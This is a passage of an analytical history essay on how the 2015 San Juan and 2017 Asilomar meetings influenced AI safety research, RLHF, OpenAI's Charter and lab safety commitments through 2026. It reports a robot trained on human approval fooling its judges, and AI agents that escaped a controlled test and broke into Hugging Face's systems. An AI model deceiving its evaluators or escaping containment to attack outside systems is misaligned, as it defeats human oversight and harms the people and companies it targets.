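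Amodei and his co-authors proposed experiments on each problem that researchers could run on existing systems. They thought researchers could discuss accidents productively without mentioning superintelligence, and that extreme scenarios often made the discussion too speculative. Amodei defended this approach again in 2017, saying that studying the mundane failures of present systems "seems less scary and a lot saner" than warning people about a problem fifty years away, according to Axios' *Google and Musk move to prevent AI apocalypse* (2017). Safety may therefore have become respectable partly because researchers stopped talking about the intelligence explosion, which had filled an afternoon in San Juan. The research agenda that came out of San Juan had already moved some way in this direction by including short-term problems and using a robot vacuum cleaner as an example.

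The San Juan meeting helped "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" but did not cause it. "Concrete Problems" cites the open letter. According to its acknowledgements, Christiano was supported by his FLI grant, and Legg, Sutskever and Norvig were among those who gave detailed comments. But Amodei, the first author, does not appear in the records of the meeting, and he was already discussing AI risk with Yudkowsky in 2014. FLI's grants did involve him further in the subject, because he joined the panel that reviewed the applications in 2015. Open Philanthropy thought four of the winning projects would probably have failed in the first round without his support.

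By June 2017 both DeepMind and OpenAI had safety teams. That December, Fortune reported that DeepMind was testing programs in simple grid games to find out whether people could switch them off, whether they caused side effects, and whether they coped when conditions changed. The last two tests match problems on Amodei's list. However, the founders of both labs had made safety part of their plans from early on, so the labs would probably have set up such teams without FLI. The subject also did not become fashionable inside DeepMind. A former member recalled in *What just happened?*, an essay about the history of alignment research, that Legg's safety team struggled to recruit and mostly hired people without a traditional machine learning background.

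Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) mention in *Learning through human feedback* that DeepMind also helped to found the Partnership on AI, an industry body. They present this as part of DeepMind's wish to develop AI responsibly and do not connect it with FLI. The only apparent link to the San Juan meeting is that the meeting came first.

### Learning from human preferences

OpenAI and DeepMind announced their joint paper on 12 and 13 June 2017. Christiano, Amodei and Tom Brown worked on it for OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Legg for DeepMind. The paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, is about training a program to do something that people can recognise but can't easily define.

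In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a formula that gives the program points for what it does, and the program learns to earn as many points as it can. This works for a video game with a score. It is much harder to write a formula for scrambling an egg, and a program may find a way to score well under a bad formula without doing what anybody wanted. So Christiano and his colleagues had the program learn the reward function from people. Three processes run at the same time:

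1. The program acts in a simulated world and learns to earn as much *predicted* reward as possible. A second neural network, the reward predictor, supplies the predictions.
2. The system picks pairs of video clips of the program's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and a person says which clip is better, or that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared.
3. The reward predictor adjusts itself to fit all the comparisons made so far.

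The third step needs a rule that turns predicted rewards into predicted choices. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the total predicted rewards of two clips, the chance that a person prefers the first is exp(*R*₁)/[exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)]. If the totals are 2 and 1, for example, the person has a 73 per cent chance of choosing the first clip. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time, which lowers the figure to 71 per cent. If people keep choosing the second clip, the predictor raises its reward estimate for that kind of behaviour, and the program starts to do more of it.

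Comparisons are valuable, so the researchers trained three predictors and usually asked about the pairs on which the three disagreed most. On some tasks, this rough method worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

The researchers first tried the system on tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the system and used only to measure its success. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough for it to do nearly as well as a program trained on the real rewards. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the system learned a good deal on most of them but never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, it beat a standard program trained on the game's score, because people gave it credit for getting closer to other cars before it had passed any.

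According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick by hand, but the resulting backflip was clumsier.

The main result was that training a program on human judgements had become cheap. People had to judge less than 1 per cent of what the program did. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated that about 5,000 comparisons cost $36 at the American minimum wage, and that the computing cost $25. Earlier researchers had trained programs this way, but on much simpler tasks.

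When people gave all their feedback at the start, a program playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it kept hitting the ball back and forth. A simulated robot failed to grasp an object and instead put its hand between the object and the camera, which made it look as if it was holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the image that made depth easier to judge. But the problem remains for harder tasks, because a system trained on human approval can learn to deceive the people judging it.

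There is little evidence that the meetings led to this work. The acknowledgements thank both labs for encouraging the collaboration and do not mention a conference. Christiano and Legg had both attended the San Juan meeting, and Legg and Amodei had sat on the same panel at Asilomar five months before the paper appeared. But Legg had already commented on the draft of *Concrete Problems* in 2016, so the three men were in contact before Asilomar. Leike and colleagues said the labs collaborated because safety research should be open so that good practices can spread.

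FLI's grant to Christiano is a better link between the meetings and the joint paper. His project summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023) proposes a system whose behaviour depends on what a human operator would have done, without consulting the operator on every decision. A reward predictor similarly stands in for a person who can't watch everything, but the method is different. Christiano had also already been working on alignment since about 2013. The meetings probably helped the paper a little, through the grant and these acquaintances.

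Whatever its origin, the collaboration is good evidence that the rivalry between OpenAI and DeepMind had limits. OpenAI announced that the two labs planned to keep working together on long-term safety. Three months later, Brockman and Sutskever wrote the email saying they shared Musk's fear of a dictatorship under Hassabis. Researchers at the two labs evidently trusted each other more than their leaders did. That makes the enmity in the 2013 race model hard to measure, because people in the same lab can have different attitudes towards its rivals.

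### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of how it would pursue its mission. In it, OpenAI said it was concerned that late-stage AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI said it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

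The promise went well beyond Asilomar's race-avoidance principle, which was only that teams should cooperate on safety standards. It would also have mattered most in a close race. In the 2013 model, a leader that knows a hostile rival is close behind has to skimp on precautions to stay ahead, but it can take full precautions if the rival gives up and helps.

But the promise left OpenAI a lot of discretion. OpenAI would decide whether a rival's values were good enough and whether the rival cared enough about safety. It would also have to estimate the rival's chance of success, which is difficult if labs keep their progress secret. The promise did not require OpenAI to slow down if it was ahead. Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI said it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because advocating safety would not be enough. A lab with that policy will usually find reasons to think it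 should be the one to build AGI.

Altman, Sutskever, Amodei and Clark had all been at Asilomar fifteen months earlier, when participants discussed AI races. The meeting may have helped them settle on this promise, but no direct evidence connects it to the Charter. OpenAI said it had refined the strategy over two years with advice from many people. Its founders also had their own reasons to worry about a close race, and the 2013 paper had already recommended merging projects.

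OpenAI was still relying on the promise in 2023, when Altman cited it in *Planning for AGI and beyond* as one of the ways the company had tried to give itself the right incentives. On 26 April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five new principles that did not include it. Altman wrote only that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) reported this as the end of the promise to step aside. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website that June, with the promise unchanged, but by then OpenAI (2026) was describing its work as guided by the five principles. OpenAI seems to have abandoned the promise in practice without formally withdrawing it.

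One reason may be that the promise always fitted badly with OpenAI's original purpose. Helping a rival finish first would leave one project in control of AGI, which OpenAI's founders had set out to prevent. The first of the new principles is to resist the concentration of power. In April 2026 Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power", as Musk had in 2015, and according to Euronews he wanted "no one to have the ring". That view is incompatible with a promise to help a rival get it. A less flattering explanation is commercial pressure. By 2026 OpenAI had large investors and was competing with Anthropic, which was at least plausibly a safety-conscious project with a chance of winning.

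### How safety research helped to build ChatGPT

The method that Christiano and his colleagues tested on backflips is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI later used it to train language models, including ChatGPT, which did more than any other product to intensify the race. The best example of cooperation on safety may therefore also have accelerated the race.

*What just happened?*, whose author worked at DeepMind from 2018 and at OpenAI from 2021, argues in detail that people who described their work as alignment research did much to advance capabilities at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Before ChatGPT, OpenAI had used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train InstructGPT, a language model that follows instructions. OpenAI reported that its evaluators preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers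 in a neural network, to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. At DeepMind, Hassabis had expected RLHF to fail because it seemed too easy, but the company's experience with its chatbot Sparrow led him to conclude, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

The essay's second argument is about model size. Amodei wanted to give human feedback to a language model that was capable enough to discuss human values, and the early ones were not. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, recalled that they struggled to get models to follow instructions and decided, "let's just make the language models stronger." Amodei went on to lead the training of GPT-3 on 10,000 specialised chips. In 2019 Irving moved to DeepMind, OpenAI's main rival, and took OpenAI's most important strategic idea with him. He argued there that language models deserved far more attention, and in 2020 he helped to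 start DeepMind's first large one.

Some critics call Anthropic's founders moderate accelerationists, pointing out that colleagues at OpenAI wanted to enlarge the models more gradually and that Amodei and his team published their findings on scaling laws, which showed competitors what to expect from larger models. Amodei had wanted OpenAI to build GPT-3 quickly but not release it immediately, which would have left time to study it. OpenAI began selling access to it in the summer of 2020. Amodei's plan had depended on restraint from leaders he did not control, and he left the company within months.

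Christiano has defended the work on two grounds, both of which *What just happened?* disputes. One is that he thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate examples of good conversations. In reply, the essay cites the InstructGPT result, assuming that the larger model in that comparison had already learned from such examples. If that model was instead the original GPT-3, the result doesn't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of examples, and Christiano could still be right.

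His other argument is about an overhang, a stock of unused possibilities that somebody could later exploit all at once. If labs had avoided human feedback, people would have underestimated language models for longer, and progress would have been slower at first and then more sudden. The essay's objection is that this argument could defend speeding up almost anything. Someone who speeds up algorithms can say that chips will limit progress later, and someone who speeds up investment can say that ideas will. If they all succeed, nothing is left to limit progress. This is a good objection, but it shows only that the argument is easy to abuse. The overhang may still be real in a particular case.

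A simpler reply is that useful systems needed some such method anyway. Few people would pay for a chatbot that ignores instructions or insults its users, so even a company with no interest in safety would have looked for a way to train it on customers' preferences. Other researchers could also have developed the method easily. Christiano and colleagues cited a long line of earlier work on learning from human ratings, and their experiments were cheap enough for many university groups to run.

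The timing supports this reply. OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in 2017, but OpenAI did not have a language model as good as GPT-3 until 2020, and it released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. If another group had worked out how to apply human feedback to large neural networks two years later, ChatGPT might not have been delayed. The size of the models was the greater obstacle, so the decision to build larger models for safety researchers to study probably sped up progress more than the joint paper did. Safety was only one motive for that decision, as Sutskever had been asking for far more computing power since 2017 to beat Google.

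The essay's author does not claim to know whether faster progress has been bad for the world. Training with human feedback sped up progress, but it also made chatbots less likely to help with crimes or abuse their users, and it became one of the labs' main tools for controlling what their products do.

If the meetings deserve credit for the joint paper, they also share the blame for what OpenAI built with the paper's method. Blaming them for ChatGPT on that basis requires showing that the paper depended on the meetings. FLI's documented contribution was $50,000 for one of the six researchers to study a related idea, and a few occasions for some of the six to meet.

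## Whether the ties made later safety commitments possible

Defenders also credit the meetings with promises that labs made much later. They argue that people who had got to know each other in San Juan and at Asilomar could later agree to things that strangers would not have risked. Between May 2023 and November 2026, lab leaders made at least seven public commitments or appeals about the dangers of AI, and labs run by people who had attended one or both meetings took part in every one. The defence succeeds only if the ties helped to produce the commitments and the commitments affected the race.

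### From the extinction statement to Seoul

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement with more than 350 signatures. The signers called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, all signed it, according to IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023).

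The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* did not say what anyone should do about the risk, so its signers made no commitment they could later be accused of breaking. Its stated aim was to "create common knowledge" of how many experts took the worst risks seriously. Common knowledge requires each person to know that the others agree, and to know that the others know it too. This can matter in a race, because a lab leader who thinks his rivals are unworried has little reason to propose restraint to them. By Scott Alexander's account, Asilomar had done something similar for its guests, but six years later the Center for AI Safety evidently thought more was needed.

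The next promises were made to the US government, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments that President Biden announced on 21 July 2023 (WilmerHale, *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards*, 2023). Hogan Lovells' *White House announces AI companies' voluntary commitments to address AI-related risks* (2023) summarises them as promises to make sure products were safe before release, put security first and earn the public's trust. For example, the companies agreed to let outside experts test new systems for dangerous abilities and to find ways to label AI-generated pictures. Five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety research and good practice that had no power over its members' plans.

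In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments, 16 companies went further. Each promised to publish a safety framework and set thresholds above which it would consider a model's risks intolerable. If it could not keep the risks below those thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had reached them, and no regulator could punish a company that kept going. OpenAI's Charter of 2018 had left OpenAI with similar discretion.

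### The promises of 2026

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down and proposed three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as regulators place supervisors inside some banks. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did.

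The second step resembles the fifth Asilomar principle, that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, but Amodei added the limit on speed. He also warned that some forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals even when their leaders are friendly.

Altman and Musk both responded favourably to the essay, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (Bensinger and Seetharaman, Reuters, 2026) also lists the chief executives of DeepMind and Microsoft among those who called for a slowdown. Agreeing with an essay commits nobody to anything, but Altman did give something up by postponing OpenAI's stock market flotation until the company could "make confident safety decisions", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns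 day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, so the postponement did not mean it would have less money to spend.

Basu was mainly reporting on the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. The companies accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. These controls check how the companies work but don't limit how fast they may develop AI. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Kanchwala (2026) pointed out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

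On 30 November Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic wanted better protection against theft of the model and better alignment before it went ahead. This is the only one of the seven commitments in which a lab visibly gave up time, but it bound nobody else, and Anthropic was free to change its mind.

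### Who had attended

The table compares the names of the people who made each commitment with the records of the two meetings. Where companies signed and no individual had a leading role, it uses their chief executives.

| Commitment | Legally binding | At one or both meetings | At neither meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | No | 14 of the first 50 signers listed, including Altman, Amodei and Hassabis | The other 36, including Hinton |
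| White House commitments, July 2023 | No | Kent Walker (Google), Suleyman (Inflection AI), Amodei (Anthropic) | Brad Smith (Microsoft), Nick Clegg (Meta), Brockman (OpenAI), Adam Selipsky (Amazon) |
| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | No | Walker, Amodei | Smith, Anna Makanju (OpenAI) |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | No | Heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Heads of the other 13 companies |
| Call to slow down, September 2026 | No | Amodei, Altman, Musk, Hassabis | Microsoft's chief executive |
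| White House accord, September 2026 | No | Musk, Amodei | Brockman, Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Sundar Pichai (Google), Jensen Huang (Nvidia) |
| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | No | Amodei | |

The names for July 2023 come from the press pool's list of executives at Biden's speech, reproduced by The American Presidency Project (2023), and those for the accord come from TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Walker and Suleyman are the clearest examples of continuity. Both were in San Juan, where Walker, as Google's general counsel, sat on the law and ethics panel. Both were at Asilomar two years later, and in 2023 they represented competing companies at the White House.

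The overlap with Asilomar attendees is greatest where lab leaders acted on their own initiative and smaller where a government summoned them. At least four of the five chief executives who called for a slowdown in September 2026 had been at Asilomar. Of the six executives whom TechSpot names at the White House seventeen days later, only two had been. Defenders of the meetings could say they would expect this, because personal trust should matter most when nobody is forcing rivals to cooperate. But the founders who feared AI most had more reason than other executives both to accept an invitation from FLI and to call for a slowdown later. That fear would produce the overlap even if they had learned nothing at Asilomar and never spoken to each other there.

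FLI also chose its guests because they were already leading the field. Any list of the most important people in AI in January 2017 would have included Hassabis, Altman and Musk, and they were still running labs in 2023. They had plenty of other chances to meet. The New York Times reported that on 19 November 2014, six weeks before the San Juan meeting, Zuckerberg had Musk to dinner at his home in Palo Alto with LeCun and three other people from Facebook. The hosts tried to persuade Musk that his fear of AI was mistaken, but he did not change his mind. So the leaders were already discussing the danger without FLI's help, though discussing it did not always bring them closer together.

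A fairer test would compare people who attended with equally prominent people who did not. The three best-known figures in neural networks allow a very small comparison of this kind. Bengio and LeCun were both at Asilomar, but only Bengio signed the extinction statement. Hinton signed it and was at neither meeting. Two of OpenAI's founders, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba, and two of xAI's, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, also signed but do not appear in the records of either meeting. Attendance was evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for support in 2023.

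The overlap should do little to change a reader's mind about whether the ties mattered. To use invented numbers, a reader might start with a 30 per cent chance that they did. The reader might put the probability of an overlap as large as that of September 2026 at 90 per cent if the ties mattered, and still at 80 per cent if they did not, because FLI had invited the heads of the labs. By Bayes' rule, the overlap raises the chance that the ties mattered to (0.3 × 0.9)/(0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8), or about 33 per cent. The increase will be small whenever the two probabilities of the overlap are close.

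### What moved the signatories

The timing suggests that the release of ChatGPT, rather than these earlier ties, led to the commitments of 2023. In the nearly six years between Asilomar and the release, the leaders of the rival labs made no joint promise about AGI. Within eight months of the release, they had signed the extinction statement, accepted the White House's terms and set up an industry body. The ties may still have helped once the labs had a reason to cooperate, but that claim is hard to test because it would fit a gap of any length.

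ChatGPT also led the government to get involved. Axios' *Top AI CEOs will meet at White House* (2023) attributed the meeting of 4 May 2023 to the rise of generative AI, which had caught the attention of world leaders. Arati Prabhakar, the president's science adviser, invited the chief executives to "a frank discussion of the risks". According to Biden's *Readout of White House Meeting with CEOs*, Altman, Amodei, Pichai and Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended. Of the four, only Altman and Amodei had been at Asilomar, but by July all four companies had accepted the same commitments. A request from the president seems to have been enough for Microsoft and Google, whether or not their chief executives knew anyone from FLI's conferences.

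By 2026 the government's main fear was cyberattacks. Axios' *Two hours that changed AI* (2026) described an executive order that Trump was expected to sign in May, under which labs would voluntarily share new models with the government 90 days before release. According to Bensinger and Seetharaman, OpenAI disclosed that summer that its AI agents had escaped from a controlled test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither company had noticed at first. OpenAI and Anthropic later revealed several similar attacks.

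Labs' own employees were also putting pressure on them. In July, 1,171 people at leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI research done by AI. They wrote that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is the central problem in the 2013 race model. About three quarters of the signers worked at Anthropic or OpenAI. Amodei and Jack Clark, who had both been at Asilomar, signed, but so did hundreds of researchers with no connection to either meeting. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the labs were "gambling with our lives". Bensinger and Seetharaman call this the turning point. Amodei published his essay four days later.

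Direct testimony for the defence might come from a lab leader who recalled trusting a rival's word because of a conversation at Asilomar. Amodei has explained his decisions at greater length than the other signatories, and he gives different reasons. In September he wrote that two things had convinced him: AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets nobody had asked them to. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. Both developments were less than a year old. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) dated his work on the risks of AI to 2016, the year of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the year before he went to Asilomar.

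Amodei also has a theory of why labs copy each other's safety practices. He calls it a race to the top. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few people have done so, he writes, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei has an interest in believing this works, because it is his own company's strategy. But if he is even partly right, rivals who have never met or who dislike each other can still push each other towards more caution.

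Karpf suspects that money matters more than any of this. He agrees with Amodei that competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown that keeps every company in its current position benefits the leader. This explains Altman's and Musk's support less well, since their companies were behind. They may have thought they could catch up during a slowdown, or they may have agreed with Amodei about the danger.

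### The pause letter and the lost friendships

In March 2023 FLI published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it, and Musk founded xAI the same year. No lab paused, and Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign, although all three had been FLI's guests.

Six months after the pause letter, Tegmark said he had never expected an immediate pause. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that many people had been afraid to voice their anxiety for fear of being called Luddites, and that he had wanted to make the discussion feel safe. By that measure he considered the letter an overwhelming success, citing Senate hearings and polls in which most Americans favoured some kind of pause. Like FLI's praise of the San Juan meeting, this is an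 organiser's assessment of his own work, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 would have worried senators even without the letter. Still, the letter may have made it easier for lab leaders to sign the extinction statement two months after it, because newspapers were by then covering the subject widely.

In the same interview, Tegmark referred to conversations with leaders at the AI companies, who were telling him that AGI might be only a year or two away. So he still had access to them, but it did not get him a pause. The same three leaders who had not signed FLI's letter did sign the extinction statement, a single sentence that required nothing of them.

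Amodei has since explained why he disagreed with the letter, writing in September 2026 that a slowdown "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. He argued that the models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This argument about timing is a serious one, and it also implies that Amodei changed his mind because the models changed, so nothing FLI did between 2015 and 2023 had persuaded him to slow down.

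Several of the relationships had turned bad by then. Musk and Page were no longer friends, and Musk later took Altman and Brockman to court. Amodei had left OpenAI after failing to get Altman removed. In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Altman for a few days. Three of the four directors responsible, Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had been at Asilomar with him in 2017, according to the guest lists Conn published. The conference is not to blame for a quarrel six years later over how Altman ran a company, but defenders who count every shared guest as a sign of trust have to count these guests too.

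Altman and Musk supported the same appeal in September 2026, four months after a jury had found against Musk. They did not need to like or trust each other to agree that the race was moving too fast. Both had believed since at least early 2015 that AI might be catastrophic. If anything from that time helped them agree in 2026, it was probably this belief, which neither man seems to have got mainly from the meetings.

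### Tegmark's two camps

In 2025 Tegmark, who organised both meetings, wrote that the safety community had increasingly split into two camps. People in the first want to "race to superintelligence safely". They typically think superintelligence is inevitable, because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, and conclude that their own company or country should build it first. People in the second camp think nobody should race, because the result would probably be uncontrollable, or would cost people their freedom or their lives.

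Tegmark thinks the extinction statement had hidden this division, since members of both camps could sign it. A 2025 statement exposed it by calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported building it. He says he personally invited the chief executives of all the leading American labs to sign, and none did. He doesn't think company money explains everything. Someone at one of the top companies told him they would have signed but feared the effect on their career.

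Tegmark's new position is a considerable change from 2015, when FLI's open letter left every lab free to work as fast as it liked. The Asilomar principle on race avoidance, which ruled out only cutting corners, fits the first of his two camps. He may still think the meetings were right to begin with whatever the people building AI would accept, because almost nobody outside a small circle took the danger seriously in 2015.

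But his division is a problem for the defence. He associates the first camp with self-regulation and voluntary commitments, and the second with binding safety standards like those for medicines and aircraft. Every commitment in the table is voluntary, so the man best placed to claim credit for them associates such commitments with the camp he opposes.

Amodei does not fit neatly into either camp. He still rejects a pause, and he writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, an argument of the kind Tegmark attributes to the first camp. But he denies that his "race to the top" means hurrying to build safe AI before others build an unsafe kind. In November he asked for legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and would stop labs from letting their models improve their successors without limit. These rules would be binding but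 would let the labs continue towards superintelligence.

### How much the promises slowed

Only the last of the seven commitments, Anthropic's delay, has a published estimate of how much time it gained. The estimate comes from a model by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that a six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay. The forecasters think their model slightly underestimates the effect.

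The figure is low because Anthropic did not stop its other research. Its staff and existing models could spend the six weeks looking for better training methods, and the next model would presumably benefit from whatever they found. Rival labs also kept working.

Lifland thinks a different measure would do more. During a waiting period, a lab that has finished a new model may not yet use it to improve later ones, so each new model loses time before it can speed up research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period as an experiment, and Amodei wants a law that would start with 60 to 90 days. The projections assume that labs keep to the rule for as long as AI is accelerating AI research:

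| Waiting period | Median delay until AI can do all AI research | Median delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

All these medians come from very wide ranges, and the forecasters generously assumed that the longer period would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. They also want AI research and development to halt as soon as possible, which is much more than Amodei wants, so they have some reason to find his measures weak. But they describe the 14-day experiment as helpful, so it is harder to dismiss their low figure for the training delay as hostility to Anthropic.

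Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He and the forecasters could both be right, since he was describing the delay's effect on Anthropic and they were estimating how much time it gave everyone else. If Anthropic's lead was three months, it risked nearly half of that lead, while the rest of the world gained a few days. The employees had described this problem in July, and it is why they asked governments for tools that would slow all the labs together.

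The value of the delay also depends on how Anthropic uses the time. The company said it would improve security and alignment, and one commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that it was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. If better security stops a thief from copying a dangerous model, it keeps another competitor out of the race, which could be worth far more than three days of delay. No comparable estimate exists for the earlier promises. They mostly concerned testing, security and the exchange of information, and may have made particular products safer without slowing any lab.

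The meetings' share of the delay must be even smaller. If they deserve a tenth of the credit for Anthropic's decision, which seems generous given the reasons Amodei has given, they postponed dangerous capabilities by about six hours.

Lifland's main disagreement with Amodei is about China. Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risks very small, and he says little about how much that depends on other countries. Lifland and his colleagues expect that making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so they think an international agreement is probably necessary. The relationships formed in San Juan and at Asilomar would be of little use in negotiating one. Guests at Asilomar noticed in 2017 that they lacked the kind of contacts with Chinese researchers that they had with each other. Four professors at Chinese institutions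 are among the first 50 signers of the extinction statement, and none of them appears in the records of either meeting.
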